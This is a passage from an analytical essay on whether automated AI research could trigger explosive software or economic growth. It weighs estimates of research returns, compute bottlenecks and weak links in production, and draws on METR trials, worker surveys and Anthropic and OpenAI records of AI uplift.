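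The condition comes from a square table of numbers, or matrix, covering everything that accumulates, such as software, chip designs and computing equipment. Each entry shows how much faster one item accumulates when there is 1% more of another. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly repeated rounds amplify a change, is the combined strength of all the loops. If it is above 1, the loops overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

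A simplified example with invented numbers shows how loops that are too weak separately can succeed together. In the example, each loop's strength is its return under full automation multiplied by the share of the work that AI does.

| Loop | Return if fully automated | Share done by AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Output that pays for more computing | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
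| Together | | | 1.05 |

Software progress would slow down here if chips stayed fixed, because the strength of software research is only 0.7, but a little automation elsewhere would prevent that. If AI did the same share of the work in all three rows, about 13% would be enough, since the three returns add up to 7.7. Automating a twentieth of hardware research does far more than automating a twentieth of most other research because, in the past, each doubling of hardware research effort has produced several doublings of chip performance.

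In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This result weakens the objection that a software explosion must fail if returns to software research are below 1. But chips also improve and multiply in the simulation, so the explosion is not purely a software one. The six-year figure is also uncertain, because new chips need factories that take years to build. A minimum time per round rules out a singularity however much each round contributes, as Ord showed for the software loop.

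The economic loop can start before AI has any visible effect on national output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it also runs inside a single company, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and data. They think this is already happening. A company can keep growing this way while it is small compared with its suppliers. Once it tries to buy a large share of the world's chips, it pushes up prices, and its further growth depends on how much suppliers can expand.

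### What the remaining tasks can hold back

Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies the software models, has become a leading advocate of the opposing view. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links would make any acceleration slow, even once machines do most tasks.

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, each with a tenth of the workforce, and machines take over nine of them. The table shows total output relative to its starting level.

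| Machines on the nine tasks | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as productive as people | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Ten times as productive | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited, and all workers move to the tenth task | 100 times | 18 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first entry is 1 / (0.9/2 + 0.1/1), or 1.8. Automating 90% of tasks may therefore fail to double output if the machines are only moderately better than people. At an elasticity of 0.2, even unlimited machines cannot double output if workers stay in their current tasks. In the last row, output rises ten times further if nine tenths of the workforce can retrain for the one task that remains. Weak links severely limit output only when tasks are very strong complements, or when people cannot move to the work that machines leave.

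Jones and Tonetti use 0.5 and cite surveys of research on capital and labour in which the typical estimate is about the same. They also offer evidence from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that buyers spent a smaller share of their income on it while using far more.

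Their history of automation since 1950 suggests that automation is essential to productivity growth but raises productivity slowly. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch itself gains almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people do. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, almost none of the productivity growth since then would have happened, even with the better machines.

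In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates for at least 75 years. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They simulated one path that ends in infinite income, one in which people keep a few tasks forever, and one in between. The three paths are very similar for 75 years. On this evidence, the growth a model predicts for the coming decades depends very little on whether it contains a singularity.

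These figures come from a version that Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The blog Bayesian Investor makes a more basic objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks, and each year machines have taken over about 2% of those not yet automated. The blog attributes the slow growth in his model almost entirely to the elasticity, which it gives as 0.2, and expects AI to be general enough to deal with the weak links.

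A formula implicit in Jones and Tonetti's equations helps to separate these influences. When machines do their tasks at almost no cost, capital is plentiful and workers can move, output grows at a rate of roughly:

x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Growth also depends on changes in people's own productivity on the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti find have been small or even negative. If x is 2% and σ is 0.5, automation gives about 4% growth a year. If σ is 0.2, it gives 2.5%. If AI instead took over 30% of tasks in five years, x would be about 7%, and GATE's elasticity of 0.61 would give growth of about 18% a year.

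The elasticity explains less of the disagreement than the blog suggests. GATE's elasticity is fairly similar to the one Jones and Tonetti use, and the main difference is how fast automation spreads in each model. Jones and Tonetti base the pace on history, which is a reasonable starting point for a technology that enters one trade at a time but could be badly misleading if a single AI system can learn most of the remaining jobs.

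Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about their network model. Weak links do not overturn their result if machines take over new tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding because, in the formula, a steady x gives only steady growth. For growth to keep speeding up, machines must take over a larger share of the remaining tasks each year than the year before.

### Fast algorithms, slow output

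Automation in the wider economy need not keep pace with AI research. The software loop needs only a narrow set of capabilities, but economic output depends on a broad range, including managing building sites, selling insurance and caring for patients.

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the link between algorithms and broad capabilities can weaken as algorithms improve. Suppose the research loops have a total strength of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less effective at raising broad capabilities. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.1 leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so growth in broad capabilities slows down.

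Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. A laboratory can test a faster algorithm within hours and learn from the result. Laboratories have far less data on what makes a manager effective, and the effects of a manager's decision may take years to appear. The division is less sharp in practice. Progress on tasks with checkable answers would also extend to mathematics and most programming, and might then spread to work that is harder to check.

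In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), Hanson argues that a country could sensibly use mathematics tests to choose people for important jobs, because people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other things well too. But it could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice, because the world buys too little of it. For Hanson, the main question is whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a great many separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, developers have to automate the economy's tasks one field at a time, and an explosion in coding and mathematics could leave most output unchanged for years. If a few general methods are enough, broad capabilities would follow soon after narrow ones.

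Hanson's comparison is a weaker guide to what happens after the first effects. Unlike mathematical advice, AI that excels at engineering software might design better robots and so make other tasks easier to automate. How fast that happens depends on physical trials and production, which the models of narrow and broad capabilities leave out.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that growth of more than 10% a year within 10 to 15 years would need five assumptions to hold together:

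- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

They consider this combination very unlikely, and Moll has bet $40,000 on a related view in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They also note that Anthropic's scenario model reaches double digits only in its extreme case.

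Explosive technological progress seems the least necessary of the five assumptions. GATE has no growth in general technology, yet its economic growth exceeds 20% because AI adds so much labour. Rapid research would matter more if automation spread slowly, because more of the growth would then have to come from better technology.

Cyber incidents would also have to be very damaging to keep growth below 10%. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would reduce that year's growth from 15% to about 9%. Growth could then resume, and rebuilding might speed it up for a time. To hold growth down for a decade, the losses would have to keep growing with the economy, or fear of attacks would have to stop firms from using AI in important work. Such fear could do lasting harm without any single disaster, because it would slow automation.

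Fast automation is a much more demanding requirement, which the formula for weak links can quantify. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over about 5% of the remaining human tasks annually, two and a half times the pace that Jones takes from history. At that rate, people would still do 60% of their current tasks after ten years. However, the machines would have to be very cheap, workers would have to change jobs easily, and many of the tasks would require robots rather than software.

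Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. His research concerns what a system needs besides capability before people can use it in real work. Firms must find out whether a system is reliable, rearrange jobs around it and decide who answers for its mistakes. These steps take time, which makes a sudden jump in growth unlikely. They are less of an argument against fast growth ten years later, because many firms could have completed them by then.

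The Solow model rules out a shortage of buyers by assuming that whatever people do not consume is invested. In practice, a firm builds a factory only if it expects customers. If wages collapsed as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, most households would have little to spend, and the owners of machines would have to buy the output or reinvest it. Reinvestment could absorb enormous amounts of output in an industrial explosion, which consists largely of machines making more machines. But investors would still have to believe that someone would eventually want what the machines produce. The gap between GATE's $25 trillion and actual spending suggests that investors do not behave as such models assume.

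Most economic studies of AI examine how it could raise productivity, and few ask what people would want from the extra output. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that growth reflects the satisfaction of needs and wants. An AI that writes reports faster adds little to growth if nobody wanted more reports, whereas people would immediately buy a cure for a common disease.

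Even with plenty of buyers, spending can move away from the goods that machines make abundant. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on other goods, whose output grows by 2%. Total growth is 11%. As automated goods become cheaper, their share of spending may fall to a fifth. Total growth then drops to 5.6%, although neither group has slowed down. This happened on a small scale with computers. Moll and Imas list several places the money could go, including jobs too messy to automate, services that people value for the human relationship, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

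Machines may never be able to do some tasks. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives the example of a concert, where part of what the audience pays for is a human performer. The number of machines per person can keep growing, but the supply of human work is limited by the population. If people have so many machine-made goods that twice as many would add little to their lives, even a mild preference for human work could direct most spending towards it. Trammell doubts that this will happen in the long run. Many things besides human work will stay scarce, some machine-made goods will remain valuable however plentiful they become, and an evening at a concert takes time from other pleasures that may by then be far better.

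New products could also keep spending on automated goods high. A household that already has enough furniture may still pay for a medical treatment or a form of transport that does not exist today. Better AI would help overcome most of the other obstacles, such as slow adoption and slow research. But it could make shifting demand a bigger obstacle, because it would make automated goods even cheaper and so could further reduce their share of spending. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of the benefit when this happens, so people could become much better off than the growth figures indicate.

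## Research statistics: how strong the software loop has been

Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. AI companies have raised both their research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms for years, so researchers can estimate r from past data. Their central estimates range from about 0.3 to 2, depending mainly on which improvements they count and how much they think research needs chips.

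### Dividing one growth rate by another

If efficiency and effort have each grown at a steady rate, r is the ratio of the two:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. Research effort combines staff and experimental compute. Economists weight the growth of each by its share of research spending, assuming that a sensible company spends more on whatever contributes more.

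Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this calculation for OpenAI in the years after ChatGPT's release. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, which are continuous growth rates of about 0.85 and 1.3. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute took two thirds of research spending, so research effort grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing their estimate of 1.1 for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

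They also used a cruder measure of effort, the number of papers published in a field. That gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models the highest. The uncertainty ranges are wide and include values below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on these figures to conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they warn that the data are limited.

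Forethought's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, does not separately confirm earlier results. Forethought acknowledges that its simulation draws heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, as does an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which argued that the returns could be high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also took their paper-counting method from earlier work. Several publications therefore agree partly because they share data and methods.

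Both measures of effort leave out research done outside the field or company they cover. A count of language papers omits the work behind "residual connections", a technique that came largely from computer vision and is commonly used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips excludes all academic research. Effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than in companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r.

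The figures for efficiency are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume software improved at a constant pace. They suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Another limitation is that economists devised the underlying equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the equation.

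### How fast algorithms have improved

A common estimate is that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 every year. Cunningham and colleagues list two higher estimates for the whole development process, a factor of 3.5 a year and a factor of 10 a year. The second comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

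The difference arises partly because the whole process includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and developers have recently made large gains in these later stages. One estimate is that the switch to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining computation, although such models cost much more to run.

Both figures cover the whole process, so a difference in scope can't explain the gap between 3.5 and 10. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the rise in capability and subtracting the part explained by more computation. They have little information on how much computation developers have used since 2024, and any error in that amount causes an error in the estimate of progress.

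The value of r depends heavily on which of these figures is used. If research effort triples every year, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 1, a 3.5-fold gain gives 1.1, and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. An r of 2.1 would put the loop well above the threshold if chips were no obstacle.

### Researchers without more chips

In the past, companies increased their staff and computing power together. AI could multiply researchers without multiplying chips. The historical r would then apply only if the extra researchers could substitute for experimental compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

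The table shows how much research effort would grow if AI multiplied research labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
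| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, labour can replace compute and the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. At exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but r must be multiplied by labour's share of research. Ho and Whitfill put that share at a third, which cuts their paper-based estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6 and the OpenAI estimate to 0.3, all below the threshold. Below an elasticity of 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, human researchers could already cause an explosion without AI.

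Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) discusses a case that matches the third row, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If compute instead had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume, the maximum speed-up would be about 8-fold. The 900-fold increase in labour at the start of Forethought's simulation would then raise research effort only about fourfold. A fourfold speed-up sustained for a year would deliver about two years of AI progress, even though the loop would be too weak to keep accelerating.

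The enormous growth in compute per researcher is an argument against a low ceiling. If compute and researchers were strong complements, the extra compute should have become nearly useless for lack of people. The argument fails if each useful experiment also needs far more computation than it used to, because researchers would then have received more chips without being able to run more experiments.

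### One set of companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from companies' choices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, a company should shift strongly towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries.

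Computing became far cheaper over the period, and companies bought much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen even with a fixed supply of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. The largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to salaries, even as chips got cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in economic theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

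Both results held up when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where the salary data are best, or left out 2024, when AI may already have done some of the research. The first result is less secure, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but an elasticity below 1 would mean that research effort has a ceiling. The margin of error includes 1.

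The weakest figure is research compute, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute in every company and every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be wrong.

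This problem affects the second result more. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so their fixed ratio implies this number never changed. Data that hold one input constant by assumption can show little about how companies substitute another input for it. The worry about large experiments is still reasonable, but the figure of −0.10 adds little support for it.

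Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from such records and should run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or vary the algorithms and the training data separately to see which produces the gains. If most software progress turned out to come from better data, they would think an explosion less likely.

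These experiments are limited because testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but at least they would be about the right quantity.

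### Algorithms that need scale

Chips may also matter to algorithmic progress because some algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small modern models and measured how much more computation each model then needed to reach the same performance.

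Most innovations saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece after another, but the measured combined improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models, even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested.

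They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the computation used by a typical notable model in 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. Dividing computation better between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the three gains come to about 3,400. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

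The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the models of 2023 were vastly larger. Over that long an extrapolation, a small error in the trend would change the final figure considerably. The experiments also stop at the methods of 2023, before the recent gains from reinforcement learning. But the basic finding, that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, holds within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

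If the number of chips stops growing, part of the measured progress will stop too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers of the same design, each larger than the last. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Calculating r from the first comparison would attribute progress to research when it came from buying chips.

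A company with a fixed stock of compute would keep the efficiency it had already reached at its present scale, but it would no longer get the additional gains that came with larger training runs. A new invention as good as the Transformer could still bring a large jump. Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence conclusively refutes the usual assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale. They describe an extreme alternative in which training compute sets a limit on capability, and better algorithms help only until that limit is reached.

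New algorithms may also be hard to find without more chips. A method that works well only in large runs can seem unimpressive in a small test, so researchers may discard it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the improvements that help most at scale need the most computation to find and validate. This finding supports whichever of Whitfill and Wu's two models is less favourable to a software explosion, though it comes from a period when companies had strong reasons to look for methods suited to ever larger runs.

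### A threshold of 15%

The return to research is one part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by two others: how much AI capability rises with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with more capable AI. The product must exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration.

They take r as 1, because efficiency, company staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI derives from models' results on many benchmarks. The index has risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, which makes the capability slope 6.5.

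Little evidence exists for the remaining quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. That extra research improves algorithms by 15%, which raises the index by one more point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

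To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Estimates of the benefit to engineers at that time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, the gain is:

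4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9% a point

This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching that threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own estimates in a company survey. Those engineers used Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8, so the two numbers describe different models. The fourfold figure is also for labour productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 60%.

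The value of r can shift the result just as far in the other direction. The table gives the same calculation for the three estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Loop strength if all research becomes 4 times as productive | Loop strength if only labour does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
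| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Only the most favourable combination gives an r above 1, and that r is probably too high because research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms are improving faster because companies put in more effort, r has not risen.

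The slope of 6.5 is also open to question. It comes from models that used different amounts of compute, so it applies to algorithms only if compute and better algorithms are interchangeable, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues still consider it the best-measured quantity in the calculation.

### Old averages and recent change

The most serious weakness is that the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI made engineers 1.3 times as productive after 8 of the 16 points and 4 times as productive after all 16. The average return would still be 9% a point, but it would be 3% in the first half and 15% in the second. The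 loop would then have roughly reached the threshold, even though the average was well below it.

Critics of the explosion argument put the loop much further from the threshold. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The calibration gives a similar gap when labour is a third of research effort and efficiency triples each year, with a strength of 0.19, about a fifth of the threshold. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but he thinks that even fully autonomous research would face diminishing returns at every step and that a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

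Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), examines the effect of adding more AI agents. Many agents in parallel can solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from adding agents. Naam concedes that experimental data are scarce and that results from today's models may not hold for later ones.

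The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. Each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and their model of the loop suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but a fast-growing AI workforce could still compensate.

All these estimates depend on data from years when people did most of the research. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The strongest sign of recent change comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and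 October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on compute had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

Even if AI caused all of the speed-up, a doubling would not show that the loop had crossed the threshold. A loop with a strength below 1 still amplifies the progress that comes from more staff and chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibrated model, a loop of strength 0.56 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace with a loop that would fade if the company's supply of chips stopped growing.

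## Experiments and company records: how much AI speeds up AI research now

The *uplift* from AI is the factor by which it raises the productivity of a worker or a research team. Experimenters can measure uplift on individual tasks by allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others. They can't run the same comparison on a whole AI company, so evidence about entire research programmes comes from company records, where AI's effect is hard to separate from the effects of new staff, chips and ideas.

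### Trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025, with AI tools that are now long out of date. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists on large open-source projects and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. AI made the developers take 19% longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

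The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, and its margin of error ran from 2% to 39%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between developers' impressions and METR's measurements still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150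 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made their hours hard to count.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would leave out most of what an AI company does. The developers were fixing and extending existing programs, and didn't have to choose between research ideas or wait for scarce chips. Saving an hour on one task also doesn't necessarily mean the next AI model will be finished an hour sooner.

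### What workers say about themselves

Surveys can cover more kinds of work, but they rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

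Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed the display. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, though it is harder to estimate.

METR suspects that some of the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Respondents put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, but the first trial, which was running at that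 time, measured a slowdown. That trial involved different people and different work, however.

### When an AI agent is cheaper than a person

METR (July 2026) proposed measuring what AI can do alone on a research problem by the agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvements. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then run out, while people keep finding more. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 is therefore better value than a person on projects that cost less than that and worse value on larger ones.

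METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds. Two of the most active told METR that cutting it by a further 1% takes roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail, according to The Decoder.

METR then had six AI models try to improve the record-holding code, with a budget of about $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%, so the best agent had improved the code by roughly 1.3% when people became the better investment.

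The contest suits agents in some ways, because it has a clear score and each training run takes less than two minutes. But the timings vary so much that checking a result takes many runs. The experiment excludes people and agents working together, which is how AI companies mostly use AI. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. The agents had constant access to powerful chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. A better set-up would lower the cost, but METR doubts it would improve the best result.

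Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports a much stronger result on a similar problem. In the test, an AI model must speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

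The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's starting code left a lot of room for improvement, while the contest code left less after 78 successive records. Together they suggest that AI is very good at making the improvements an expert would make, but much weaker where experts have already searched hard for improvements. Frontier research contains both kinds of problem, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions.

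### What the companies report

Favaro and Clark also report that the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

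Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to that job for so long, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of work. The extra code also created a new bottleneck because people had to review it.

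The most relevant figures come from Anthropic's test of research judgement, which used 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed AI models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

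Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made poor choices. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore suggests that the models improved, but the test can't show whether AI has better research judgement than people. An AI judge that knows the ending may also favour suggestions that another AI would make.

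In an Anthropic study on AI safety, agents chose and ran all the experiments themselves. They studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

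The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's description of the model's abilities and risks, included this result but put AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. In a smaller survey for the same document, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

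All these figures come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the ones in *When AI builds itself*, which appeared days after the company filed to go public.

OpenAI's most striking figure is that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows that OpenAI now considers AI coding worth a good deal of its scarce computing power, but it measures an input to research, not how much faster the research goes as a result.

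### From faster code to faster research

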